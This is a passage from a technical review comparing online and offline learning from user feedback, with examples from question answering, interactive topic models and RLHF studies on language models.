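On the first three datasets, which all use Wikipedia paragraphs, online learning did better when the starting model was weak, and offline learning did better when the starting model had been trained on 256 or 1,024 correct answers. The researchers credit the offline gains to a better training routine, with several passes through the data and a learning rate that falls over time. They suggest, but did not test, that an online system could get some of the same benefit by replaying stored feedback.

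The final score also doesn't count the answers users received while the model was learning. On SQuAD, starting from 64 examples, the online version gave exactly the right answer 43% of the time during learning. The offline version's users had only the starting model, which was right 5% of the time. Over the dataset's 86,588 questions, the difference is about 33,000 correct answers. When the model started from 1,024 examples, the figures were 56% and 50%, a difference of about 5,000 correct answers. Users therefore lose much less by waiting for an update when the model is already good, as a present-day chatbot usually is.

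Online learning is also less reliable when the model starts out weak. In five runs of the HotpotQA experiment, each with a different set of 64 examples, four models ended between 66.8 and 69.7, but one that started at 6.7 fell to 1.4. A model that is almost never right gets almost no positive feedback to learn from. With 1,024 examples, all five runs ended between 70.5 and 71.9.

### Mistaken feedback

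Gao and colleagues then reversed a random 8% or 20% of the reactions. Wherever online learning had worked with clean feedback, 8% noise hardly changed the final score. With 20%, learning could fail if the starting model was weak, as it did on SQuAD with 64 examples.

The less accurate the starting model is, the more of its positive feedback rewards mistakes. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and one reaction in five is wrong. If 50 answers are right, they get 40 positive reactions and the 950 wrong answers get 190, so about five in six positive reactions reward a mistake. If 500 are right, the right answers get 400 positive reactions and the wrong ones get 100, so the share falls to one in five.

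Even with 8% noise, most of the positive reactions the weak model received early on would be false (76 out of 122), but it still learned. This is probably because the correct reactions reinforced the same general skill, while the false ones rewarded unrelated mistakes.

The researchers also tried the coarse, variable and harsh ratings that Nguyen and colleagues had simulated for translation, and these made almost no difference. Answers copied from a paragraph tend to be either right or completely wrong. In one check, about 85% had an overlap score of exactly 0 or 1, so there were few partly correct answers for a rater to misjudge.

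A program had matched the questions in TriviaQA and SearchQA with text from the web, so the recorded answers, and therefore the rewards, were probably less reliable. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, models should be updated offline when feedback is noisy. But from 1,024 examples, online learning improved the model on both datasets, while offline learning made it much worse.

This is evidence that a large batch doesn't reliably protect against bad rewards. It applies less to a carefully cleaned batch, because the researchers trained on the log without cleaning it. They didn't establish why the offline runs did so much worse, although going over the same mistaken rewards three times may have contributed. Testing could at least have caught the offline failures before release, whereas users would have seen the online collapse on SearchQA with 64 examples.

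### Moving to a new subject

An operator may have plenty of correct answers for an old subject but none for a new one. Gao and colleagues simulated this by training a model on one complete dataset and then giving it feedback on another. Online learning improved the score by more than two points in 22 of 30 combinations of datasets.

Online learning usually did better than offline learning. The largest gaps were on TriviaQA, where two models' scores dropped sharply with offline learning but changed little with online learning. One of them, trained on NewsQA, scored 3.2 after offline learning and 65.1 after online learning.

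On HotpotQA, the gap between online and offline feedback was widest for the model with the lowest initial score. This model, trained on TriviaQA, scored 0.2 before any feedback, 73.0 after online feedback and 56.6 after offline feedback. A model trained on SQuAD started at 66.7 and reached almost equal scores, 75.9 with online feedback and 75.1 with offline feedback. The researchers suggest that online learning benefits from feedback on answers the model gives after it has partly adapted.

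Feedback couldn't rescue every combination. The model trained on SQuAD scored 23.5 on SearchQA before feedback and 4.2 afterwards.

If several older models are available, the operator also has to choose between them. Ye, Xie and Ng (2023), in *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering*, started with five models, each trained on a different dataset, and adapted them to a sixth. Training all five on every question would have cost too much. One method they tested picks a single model for each batch of 16 questions, namely the model $k$ with the highest value of

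$$\bar\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_k}}.$$

Here $\bar\mu_k$ is the model's average reward so far, $n_k$ is the number of questions it has answered, and $N$ is the total for all models. The second term is a bonus for models that have answered few questions. Suppose a model trained on news has averaged 0.70 over 900 questions and one trained on trivia has averaged 0.60 over 100. Their bonuses are 0.12 and 0.37, which bring their scores to 0.82 and 0.97, so the trivia model gets the next batch. Its bonus shrinks as it answers more questions. On HotpotQA, the method soon settled on one model, which answered 98.6% of all the questions.

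In the paper's own method, a form of dueling bandits, the user sees answers from two models and picks the better one or states no preference. Both models then train on the preferred answer. A program again simulated the users. The table gives F1 scores for one of the two language models tested.

| New dataset | One answer, marked right or wrong | Two answers, both models learn | Two answers, without shared learning |
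|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.1 | 83.4 | 79.3 |
| HotpotQA | 69.1 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| Natural Questions | 62.0 | 65.5 | 61.4 |
| NewsQA | 55.1 | 59.7 | 51.9 |

Feedback comparing two answers was no more useful than a simple verdict on one, perhaps because the preferred answer only has to be less wrong than the other. The gain came from letting one model learn from another's better answer. This method also requires the user to read two answers to every question.

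Ye and colleagues describe an offline variant but did not test it. While feedback arrives, the system updates only the averages it uses to choose a model, and the operator later fine-tunes the chosen model on the collected feedback. This division looks sensible. Updating the averages takes little compute and is easy to reverse, so it can happen at once, while changing the weights takes more compute and can wait for checks.

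### Nine rounds with human questioners

*Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used feedback from people instead of a program. Paid crowdworkers chose a topic and an aspect of it, such as Saladin and his death, and asked something they didn't know. They saw the Wikipedia paragraph only afterwards, so many of their questions had no answer in it. The model first decided whether the paragraph contained an answer and, if so, selected a span of text. The worker then marked the model's response as correct, partially correct or wrong.

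The researchers gave separate rewards for the model's two decisions.

| Model's decision | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paragraph has no answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The paragraph has an answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| This span is the answer | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

If a worker marks a span as wrong, the model may have chosen the wrong words or been wrong to answer at all. The decision to answer therefore gets a reward of 0, which leaves it unchanged. A mistaken "no answer" gets a much larger penalty because models in the pilot studies gave that reply too often.

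The weights stayed fixed while workers asked questions in each round. Training then continued from those weights, with half of each batch taken from the latest round and half from earlier ones. The researchers call this offline learning, although the model was updated periodically, with a warm start and replay. They point out that working in rounds also means developers don't have to build training into the live system.

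Over nine rounds and just over 1,800 interactions, the F1 score rose from 39 to 67. Each round had about 200 interactions, as many as the router chatbot gets in a day. In a sample of 100 interactions from the first round, 18% of the workers' feedback marks were wrong, even though the workers had the paragraph in front of them. The researchers removed workers who abused the system, for example by always asking the same question, but otherwise left the errors in.

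The researchers also collected test questions while workers were using the system. After some workers typed a question, the system asked them to find the answer themselves instead of showing them the model's answer. Two other people then answered each of these questions. The workers couldn't know in advance which questions the system would use for testing, so the test matched what people really asked.

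The result shows that small periodic batches can work with imperfect human feedback. The main experiment didn't include one large batch or an update after every question, so it doesn't show that nine rounds are better than either.

### How well can users judge an answer?

Answers are harder to check when a glance at one sentence isn't enough. In *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) built a system that answered questions about Covid-19 with passages from health agencies' websites. Crowdworkers rated its answers and explained their ratings in writing. Other people then judged whether each of 60 answers was correct, partially correct or incorrect.

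| Help given to the judges | Judgements that matched the original rating | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0.31 |
| Summary of the answer | 74% | 0.30 |
| Explanation written by a model | 82% | 0.71 |
| Explanation written by a person | 88% | 0.80 |

One question was about restrictions on people landing in the United States, but the answer was about sick passengers on flights there. The question and answer shared many words, but according to the explanations, the answer did not address the question.

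The figures probably overstate how much explanations improve judgement, because the researchers counted a judgement as accurate if it matched the original rating, and an explanation of that rating makes it easier to guess. Only two people judged each answer in each condition. An explanation can also be persuasive but wrong. If a chatbot shows users its explanations and then learns from their ratings, a misleading explanation could turn scattered errors into a bias that many users share.

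Asking people narrower questions may produce more reliable feedback. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) found that people agreed more about specific aspects of a long answer than about which of two answers was better, because the aspects were defined more concretely.

### Changing the search or the documents

Li and colleagues' system finds passages rather than writing text, so feedback can improve it without changing the original model. The researchers collected 9,434 pieces of feedback and used about 70% of them to train a reranker, a second model that estimates how likely a person is to call each of the original system's five proposed passages excellent. Adding this estimate to the original score can move a better passage to the top.

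| System | Alone | With reranker trained on feedback | With reranker trained on feedback and original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed system | 64.8% | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| Stronger system | 67.4% | 69.1% | 70.1% |

The percentages measure how often the top passage was the right one. Nobody had given feedback on the stronger system, so the same feedback remained useful after the model that produced the rated answers had become outdated. The reranker also helped with questions about Canada, for which the researchers had collected no feedback. But it lowered the deployed system's accuracy on questions about the World Health Organization from 81.2% to 77.1%.

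The written comments helped accuracy less than one might expect. A reranker that wrote an explanation before predicting the rating did slightly worse than one that predicted only the rating. *Pistis-RAG* (2024) also trains the ranking stage, but with simulated feedback on 10 million examples, which took about two years of processor time to generate.

In a system that both searches for documents and writes answers, the operator has to work out which part caused a bad answer. Gao and colleagues mention this as an open difficulty in their 2022 paper. Suppose a customer asks the router chatbot where the reset button is and gives the answer a thumbs down. If the search found the manual for a different router, the ranking needs to be improved. If it found the right manual but the model answered incorrectly from it, training the model may help. If the manual is out of date, someone has to correct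 it.

When a user rejects an answer that faithfully reported an outdated document, training the model on that feedback could do harm by discouraging a faithful answer. Correcting the document takes effect with the next question and doesn't change the model's other answers. It can also make old feedback misleading, since a thumbs down on the outdated instructions doesn't apply to the corrected ones. The operator should therefore record which version of a document each rated answer used.

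Written comments can help identify what went wrong. In a sample of 100 comments that Li and colleagues examined, people often pointed out irrelevant or missing content. A complaint about irrelevance suggests a problem with the search, while one about missing content may mean the document needs another paragraph.

Positive feedback can also reveal gaps in the documents. When a user marks "the paragraph has no answer" as correct, the model was right, but the user still has no answer. Rewarding the model won't supply the missing information. The operator could use a list of the most common questions of this kind to decide which documents to add.

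### Questions written to fool a model

*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which people wrote questions that a question-answering model would get wrong. The researchers used the questions to test models, and their main experiments report no retraining on them. The study is therefore good evidence about how to collect difficult questions, but not about how to update a model. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use it in their survey to illustrate offline updates, and say the questions were used for adversarial training, which means training a model on examples designed to defeat it.

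The writers were fans of Quizbowl, a trivia contest in which the clues in each question get easier and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As they typed, an interface showed the model's top five guesses, the point at which it first got the answer right and the words that had influenced it most. One writer began a question about Johannes Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answered correctly. The writer then replaced the name with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna, and the model guessed Chopin.

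In this way, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 against a search-based system and 406 against a neural network. The questions were no harder for people. In a trial with 60 new questions and 60 ordinary ones, players got 89.7% right on the new questions and 84.2% on the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The new questions were much harder for computers. The accuracy of a model that no writer had targeted fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on those from the first round. A stronger system had beaten human experts 475–200 on ordinary questions but lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the new ones.

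A developer who does want to train on such questions has good reason to collect them in a batch, because they are deliberately unrepresentative. Noise is less of a concern, since the writers know the right answers. Suppose the router company's staff write 30 questions for which "restart the router" is the wrong advice. If the chatbot updates after each one, it may recommend restarts less often, even to the many customers who need one. In a quarterly batch with 18,000 ordinary ratings, the same questions would make up less than 0.2% of the data, and the developer could give them more weight if tests showed that this was safe.

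A fixed model also gives the writers a fixed target. If the weights changed after every question, a trick that worked once might soon stop working, and nobody could tell whether the model had learned the underlying lesson or only that question. With a batch, the developer can check this by training the model on half of the questions and testing it on the rest.

Some questions may not be worth training on. Questions written to fool the neural network barely affected the search-based system, which suggests that they exploited weaknesses specific to one type of model. A developer who is about to replace the model can first test the stored questions on the new one and keep only those it still gets wrong.

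## Why do interactive topic models update at once?

People refining a topic model need it to update at once because they look at the result of one correction before deciding on the next, whereas people writing questions to fool a model are better off if it stays fixed while they work.

A topic model sorts a large collection of documents by theme. In the router company's customer messages, for example, it might group "parcel", "courier" and "late" into one topic and "invoice", "refund" and "price" into another, because the words in each group often occur together. The user supplies the messages and the number of topics but no labels, then works out what each topic is about from its most probable words.

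The topics often have faults, such as mixing two themes, nearly duplicating another topic, or making no sense. An interactive topic model lets the user correct these faults, for instance by removing a word or merging two topics. According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, such systems widely use online updates.

### How a topic model finds its topics

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in which a topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. A delivery topic might give "parcel" a probability of 4% and "invoice" almost none. A document is a mixture of topics, such as 70% delivery and 30% billing.

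LDA assumes that each word in a document is generated by randomly drawing a topic from the document's mixture of topics, then randomly drawing a word from that topic. People don't write this way, but the assumption lets an algorithm infer the topics from the words. LDA ignores word order and has no information about what words mean, so it relies entirely on which words occur in the same documents.

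Gibbs sampling is a common way to work backwards. It begins with a topic for every word in every document, usually chosen at random, and then goes through the collection again and again. At each word, it sets the current assignment aside and draws a new topic $t$ with probability

$$P(z = t) \;\propto\; (n_{d,t} + \alpha)\,\frac{n_{w,t} + \beta}{n_t + V\beta}.$$

Here $n_{d,t}$ is the number of other words in the document that belong to topic $t$, $n_{w,t}$ is the number of times the same word belongs to $t$ elsewhere in the collection, $n_t$ is the total number of words in the topic, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. A topic is therefore likely if it already accounts for much of the document and many other uses of the word. The priors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like small numbers of imaginary occurrences, so a topic with a count of zero can still be chosen.

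### Removing a word

Suppose the router company's model has two topics, delivery and billing, with 1,000 words assigned to each. The vocabulary has 1,000 words, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.01. Customers who write "package" usually mean their internet package, but the model has assigned the word to delivery 30 times and to billing 10 times. The sampler reaches "package" in a message with six other words, four assigned to delivery and two to billing.

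A user who notices the mistake removes "package" from the delivery topic. *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020) describes a system that handles such a request by clearing every assignment of the word to that topic and lowering the word's prior there to 0.000001. The table shows why both steps are useful.

| Change to the model | Score for delivery | Score for billing | Probability of delivery |
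|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 × 30.01 / 1,010 = 0.122 | 2.1 × 10.01 / 1,010 = 0.021 | 85% |
| Lower prior only | 0.122 | 0.021 | 85% |
| Cleared assignments only | 4.1 × 0.01 / 980 = 0.00004 | 0.021 | 0.2% |
| Both | 4.1 × 0.000001 / 980 = 0.000000004 | 0.021 | 1 in 5 million |

Lowering the prior alone has almost no effect, because the 30 existing assignments outweigh it. Clearing the assignments causes most of the change here, but it's less reliable in a message whose other six words all belong to the delivery topic. In such a message, "package" would still have a 6% chance of returning to that topic, and each return makes the next one more likely.

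The system then runs a few more passes over the collection, starting from the current assignments, and other words can now move too. For each of the four remaining delivery words in the message, the rest of the message was split 4 to 2 in favour of delivery. With "package" in billing, the split is 3 to 3, so some of these words may also move to billing. This helps only if the customer was writing about a subscription.

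This kind of update falls between the formulas for offline and online learning. It continues from the model's current state, as an online update does, but it also revisits every stored document, so the original data still influences the model.

Fitting a new model would satisfy the same request but could change everything else. The delivery topic might be numbered 8 instead of 3, since topic numbers are arbitrary, or it might split in two. In neural networks, the choice between restarting and continuing mostly affects accuracy, computation and the removal of bad data. With an interactive topic model, restarting would also force a user who has just spent ten minutes reading the topics to read them all again.

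### How much should the model relearn?

*Interactive Topic Modeling* (Hu, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2014) lets users say which words belong together and which don't. The model treats the chosen words as a group, and it draws the group first and then one word from it. A large prior within the group makes a topic use all the group's words about equally, and a tiny prior makes the topic use mostly one of them.

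At the US National Institutes of Health, one topic in a 700-topic model mixed research on the urinary and nervous systems. When a user separated "bladder" from "spinal cord", the topic lost most of its urinary terms and gained related words such as "injured" and "locomotor". The original model had already run for tens of thousands of passes, so running it longer probably would not have fixed the fault without the user's help.

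In another example, a model of about 2,000 *New York Times* editorials had one topic on the Soviet Union and another on Russia after its collapse. A user who wanted one topic to cover both could link nine words, including "soviet", "russia" and "yeltsin". The two topics then merged into one, which also gained the word "moscow", and the leftover topic shifted to democratic movements in other countries. The other 18 topics stayed almost the same.

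After such a request, the system has to decide which assignments to clear. Hu and colleagues considered four options:

- every assignment in the collection, which amounts to starting again
- every assignment in documents that contain one of the chosen words
- only the assignments of the chosen words themselves
- none

The researchers compared the last three on messages from 20 internet discussion groups. A program simulated the user, adding one word to each of 20 word lists in each of 21 rounds. After every round, the researchers tested how well a classifier could tell from a message's topics which group it came from. Clearing whole documents worked best, probably because a misplaced word is a sign that its neighbours are misplaced too. Accuracy rose as the number of passes per round increased from 10 to 100, but so did the waiting time, so the researchers settled on 30 passes.

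A model given all the word lists at the start was more accurate than any version that received them gradually, after the same total number of passes. This favours the offline approach, but it assumes that users can name every correction in advance. Hu and colleagues argue that people often can't see small problems until they have fixed the large ones.

Real users gained less than the simulated one. In an online test with crowdworkers, who had no specific goal, the best users improved the classifier's accuracy, but the median improvement was about zero. In another study, ten people spent up to 15 minutes refining a topic model of debates in the US Congress, while ten others could only browse its topics. Most people who refined the topics brought them closer to the bills under debate. Both groups then answered ten questions about the debates, and their scores did not differ significantly.

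### What users think of delay and surprise

Renner tested the system from the "package" example with twelve people, nine of whom had never used a topic model. The study first appeared in a 2018 paper that Renner published as Alison Smith. Participants had up to 20 minutes to organise 9,178 Twitter complaints about airlines into useful categories, starting from ten topics. They could add, remove or reorder words, remove documents, split or merge topics, and ban a word from the whole model. The initial model had taken 300 passes, while each update took 30 passes and finished in 0.09 to 0.63 seconds.

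Participants mostly made simple changes. Eleven of them removed words, a total of 270 times, but only one split a topic. Average topic coherence, which measures how often a topic's top words occur together in Wikipedia, rose from 0.024 to 0.027. Satisfaction rose from 4.7 to 5.2 out of 7, but this increase could be due to chance.

Nobody found the short waits the most frustrating part of the task. Renner also asked how longer waits would have affected the task. Seven people thought a ten-second wait would do no harm, and two of them thought it might help, for example by making the change easier to notice. Only two people would have accepted 30 seconds without changes to the interface, and most ruled out two minutes.

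Eight participants noticed changes they hadn't asked for. Two were pleased because the words that replaced the ones they had removed improved the topic. Three didn't mind, and three were unhappy, including one who lost a good topic and wanted a way to freeze it. The most common main frustration was difficulty remembering what the model had looked like before an update.

The system updated only when participants pressed a save button, so they chose their own batch size. They saved 14 times on average, but one saved 42 times and another never did. The person who never saved was afraid of having to start again, because the system couldn't undo a saved change. Four said they saved after every change, while others waited until they had finished a topic or made several changes. Some people therefore preferred small batches even in a system built for immediate updates.

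### Does the model do what the user asked?

A topic model has to fit both the documents and the user's requests, and these can conflict. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of adding a request to a model.

Two of the three methods change the priors. To move a word to the top of a topic, they add enough imaginary occurrences of it to match the topic's leading word. One uses Gibbs sampling, which draws a single topic at random for each word, and the other uses variational inference, which calculates how strongly each word belongs to each topic. The third method also uses Gibbs sampling, but it leaves the priors alone and uses a constraint to penalise unwanted assignments, so it can only redistribute the word's real occurrences.

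The researchers fitted models to 7,000 *Guardian* articles and had a program make requests that a sensible user might make. Their control score divides the actual change by the change the user wanted. If the user wants a word to rise ten places and it rises five, the score is 0.5. For new, split and merged topics, the score depends on how many of the expected words appear. Each figure in the table is an average over 100 trials.

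| Request | Priors, Gibbs sampling | Priors, variational inference | Constraints, Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Remove a document | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Merge two topics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Add a word | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Create a topic | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Split a topic | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Reorder words | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The difference is clearest for rare words. When the researchers added "injustice" to a topic about law, where it ranked 1,035th, the prior-based method with Gibbs sampling moved it to first place. The constraint moved it only to 631st, because the word didn't occur often enough in the articles to rise further.

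Reordering worked badly with every method. Renner's description of the prior-based version suggests one reason. If the user wants a word with a count of 6 to come before a word with a count of 10, the system adds 4 imaginary occurrences of the lower-count word. The two words are then tied, and the next sampling pass can put either one first.

More control isn't always better. When the program tried to create new topics from random, unrelated words, the prior-based methods produced them almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 and 1.00, while constraints scored 0.08. A user who wants to know what the documents contain may be better off with a model that doesn't readily form such topics. Constraints also tended to produce slightly more coherent topics, but by at most about 0.001.

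Renner then tested the three methods on 95 people, again with the airline complaints. This version applied every change immediately and had an undo button.

| Method | Average control score | Top words replaced in other topics per update | Average time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors, Gibbs sampling | 0.84 | 12% | 15.2 seconds |
| Priors, variational inference | 0.82 | 3% | 20.4 seconds |
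| Constraints, Gibbs sampling | 0.70 | 12% | 19.3 seconds |

Participants noticed when the constraint-based version failed to do as they asked, and they spent the least time on the task with it. They did not reliably notice how much the other topics changed, even though the amount of change varied by a factor of four. They disliked the waiting most, with 42 of the 95 mentioning it, compared with 21 who complained about a lack of control. Answers in the earlier study had suggested more patience, but those participants were only imagining a longer wait.

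Of the users, 98% thought their final model was better than the one they started with, but coherence had improved for only 42%. The coherence measure may be at fault, since it uses only each topic's top words and weights all topics equally. *Evaluating Interactive Topic Models in Applied Settings* (Gao, Norkute and Agrawal, 2024) also concludes that existing measures don't capture quality well in practical use. But people may also overrate a model because they have worked on it, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the updates helped.

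### Topic trees and written topic lists

Some systems update a hierarchy of topics instead of a flat list. Wang and colleagues describe one called *TopicSifter* (Kim and others, 2019), in which users vote documents up or down to show what interests them. The system then extends or shrinks its topic tree step by step. If a user kept voting for messages about late parcels, for example, the tree might gain a new branch under delivery while the billing branch stayed the same. The branches provide a natural limit on how far an update spreads, which a flat LDA model lacks.

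If a language model does the sorting, user feedback can change the model's prompt instead of its weights. Suppose the router company lists topics with short descriptions in the prompt and asks the model to assign each message to a topic. A user who finds messages about internet packages under "delivery" can edit that topic's description. The new description applies from the next message, and restoring the old text undoes the edit.

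Messages already sorted stay where they are until the model processes them again, which could take much longer than 30 Gibbs passes. The weights would change only if the company also trained the model on users' corrections. The company would then face the usual choice between batch and immediate updates.

### Why immediate updates suit this task

Updating at once makes more sense for an interactive topic model than for a shared chatbot, mainly because the topic model serves one person. A bad edit affects only the user who made it, and that user sees the result within seconds.

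Collecting requests from many users could make the model worse. Users reasonably have different purposes, and a model trained on their average request might suit none of them. In the crowdworker test by Hu and colleagues, some people grouped "msg" with computer words, as short for "message", while others grouped it with health words, as a food additive. Some wanted baseball and hockey in one topic, and others wanted them apart.

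The feedback also carries more information than a rating. A request to remove "package" from the delivery topic specifies both the problem and the fix, so the system doesn't need hundreds of votes to infer what the user meant. Users can still make mistakes, but they can usually see and reverse them. In Renner's second study, 36 of the 95 participants used the undo button, most often after deleting or splitting a topic.

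Immediate updates are practical because the models are small. An update can take less than a second, and the system can save the topic assignments before each change and restore them if the user objects. A slower model loses much of the advantage of updating immediately, as the complaints about waits of 15 to 20 seconds show.

### What immediate updates cost

The sampler can undo a request if the documents don't support it. Many crowdworkers grouped "mac" with "windows", but the words almost never ended up in the same topic, because people discussed the two kinds of computer in separate groups and with different vocabulary.

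Improving one topic can also damage another. When Hu and colleagues let a program choose which words to link, a confused topic about cars and health soon became a clear one about health. But a topic about research and systems lost words to neighbouring topics, and people preferred the version from a model without the links. After four rounds, people had no clear preference between the two models' versions of the health topic, because the model without the links had reached much the same result more slowly.

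Early edits influence later ones because each update starts from the assignments the previous one left. If a user merges two topics by mistake and carries on, they base every later correction on the merged version, and splitting the topic again won't necessarily bring back the original two. Hu and colleagues found that a starting model that had already run for many passes sometimes had too much inertia for the user's requests to change it.

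Gao and colleagues found that refinement made topics easier to interpret and improved predictions in some cases, but could also fit the model too closely to its training data (overfitting). A user who plans to apply the topics to next month's messages should therefore set some messages aside for testing.

Sessions are also hard to reproduce, because the result depends on the starting assignments, the random draws, the number of passes and the order of the edits. A list of the edits isn't enough, because "remove this word from topic 3" may make no sense in a new model where topic 3 is about something else. *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* (Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of this problem with an interface that lets users record every step and compare models. To repeat a session exactly, the system would also have to store the starting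 assignments and the random seed.

Links between words are easier to reuse than edits to numbered topics, because the links refer only to words. A researcher could explore the documents with immediate updates, keep the links that proved useful, and then fit several new models with all those links included from the start. If the same topics appeared each time, they would be less likely to be an accident of one session. These fits would be slower, but the researcher would no longer be waiting to make the next correction.

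## What do direct comparisons on large language models show?

Large language models that learn from feedback on their newest answers usually end up better than models trained on one fixed batch. Refreshing the model after every training step instead of every ten or so usually adds little. Only the oldest of these comparisons relied on human judges. Later studies mostly used reward models or programs that check answers, so they test the value of new answers but not of new human feedback.

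### Comparisons with human labellers

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Paid labellers picked the best of four outputs, and a reward model was trained on their choices. The researchers then used PPO to train the policy to earn higher rewards. In the offline version, labellers saw only the original model's outputs. In the online version, they kept judging the policy's latest outputs during training. The researchers refitted the reward model 19 times in that version, each time starting from its initial weights and using all the choices collected so far. The policy continued from its current weights after each refit.

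Both versions of the summariser used 60,000 human labels. Labellers preferred the online version's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its detailed results. For news articles the figure was 65%. Offline and online training with 5,000 labels performed about equally well on two style tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful way and continuing it in a vividly descriptive way. Using 20,000 offline labels instead of 5,000 made no difference either, so the models probably had little more to learn from fresh feedback on these tasks.

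In summarizing Reddit posts, an online model trained on 30,000 labels beat the one trained on 60,000 in 60% of comparisons. More labels shouldn't make a model worse, so chance differences between training runs may be almost as large as the advantage of online training. This makes the result for summaries less certain.

Online collection also made it harder to check the labellers' work. By the time the labelling company identified an unreliable worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Labellers were also rewarding copied text, perhaps because copying is a quick sign that a summary is accurate, and the team failed to notice. The final model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting feedback in batches was the right compromise, since it leaves time for quality control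 and lets engineers debug one part of the system at a time.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes such a compromise at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to chatbots with 52 billion weights and chose between two answers at each turn. Roughly once a week, the team added the new choices to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and gave the new policies to the crowdworkers. The researchers call this "iterated online" training, but they updated the model periodically, by training a new one each time.

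They had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, probably because the early chatbots had produced few very good answers to learn from. An improved policy writes more of them. The new answers were also harder to judge, since the final reward model predicted people's choices correctly 74% of the time for the early chatbots' answers but only 67% for the updated chatbots' answers. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once.

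The updated chatbots did better than one trained only on the early data, but they also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For a controlled comparison, the researchers therefore trained two chatbots on about 44,000 choices each. One used only choices between early models' answers. The other used equal parts of those choices, choices involving answers that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and choices from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture. Their preference is good evidence for spreading a fixed number of choices over successive models, although the reward model's selection of answers may account for part of the gain.

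### Why fresh answers help

To find out why online methods did better, Tang and colleagues tested five explanations with models of 770 million weights. They simulated the raters with a much larger preference model, trained on human choices, and treated its judgements as the truth. Both methods learned from the same judgements, but only the online one used a smaller preference model to compare new answers from the policy. At equal distances from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, the online policies generally did better on all four datasets.

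To test whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of answers, the researchers saved every answer from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Using the answers in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline training, although it had seen the same answers. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The answers therefore have to come from a policy close to the one in training, but not necessarily from the same version.

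Training on better answers didn't close the gap either. The starting policy's win rate stayed low when the researchers trained it offline on answers from a finished online policy. Offline training worked better if at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy. A model apparently learns little from a comparison between two answers it would hardly ever give.

Offline policies were also better at recognising the preferred answer in a stored pair, with an accuracy of 60–70%. Online policies scored around 50% or below but wrote better answers. The training objective helps to explain this. The researchers' main method, like the widely used offline method DPO, works with the quantity

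$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. Training raises $\Delta$. If the preferred answer's probability doubles and the other's halves, $\Delta$ is $\log 4$, or 1.39. But $\Delta$ is also 1.39 if the preferred answer's probability halves and the other's falls to an eighth. The policy then separates the two answers just as well, but it gives both less often, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has judged.

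The offline policies became less likely to write the preferred answers. Online training can correct this drift because the policy soon samples the answers that have become more likely, and the preference model evaluates them.

The two remaining explanations for the gap between online and offline training were the form of the objective and the size of the policy. Replacing the objective with plain imitation of the preferred answers still left a gap on most datasets, although shuffled online data then worked about as well as online training. Increasing the policy's size to as many as 11 billion weights narrowed the gap but did not close it.

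The Chatbot Arena dataset, in which people compare two chatbots' answers, was an exception throughout. There, training on shuffled data did almost as well as online training, and offline imitation did as well as online imitation or slightly better.

### Four ways to collect 200,000 choices

Unlike Tang and colleagues, Asghari and colleagues also varied when the judgements arrived. They started with a 9-billion-weight Gemma model already tuned to follow instructions, and used 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a simulator chose one.

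The simulator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chose between two responses at random, with probabilities set by their rewards, so a response with a 73% chance of being chosen still lost 27% of the time.

| Method | Source of the judged answers | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Trained once on all choices | Trained afterwards |
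| Periodic | Latest version, replaced every 25,600 choices | Restarts each period and trains on all choices so far | Restarts each period |
| Online | Current policy | Updated after every 64 choices | Updated after every 64 choices |
| Online with uncertainty-guided exploration | Current policy, with pairs selected to be informative | As above, plus 100 small networks that estimate uncertainty | Updated after every 64 choices |

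Periodic training takes more computation because each round repeats the training from earlier rounds. With 200,000 choices, it processes about 4.6 times as many batches as a single offline run. Restarting after every 64 choices would require more than 1,500 times as many batches as the offline run, so frequent updates are practical only if each one continues from the last.

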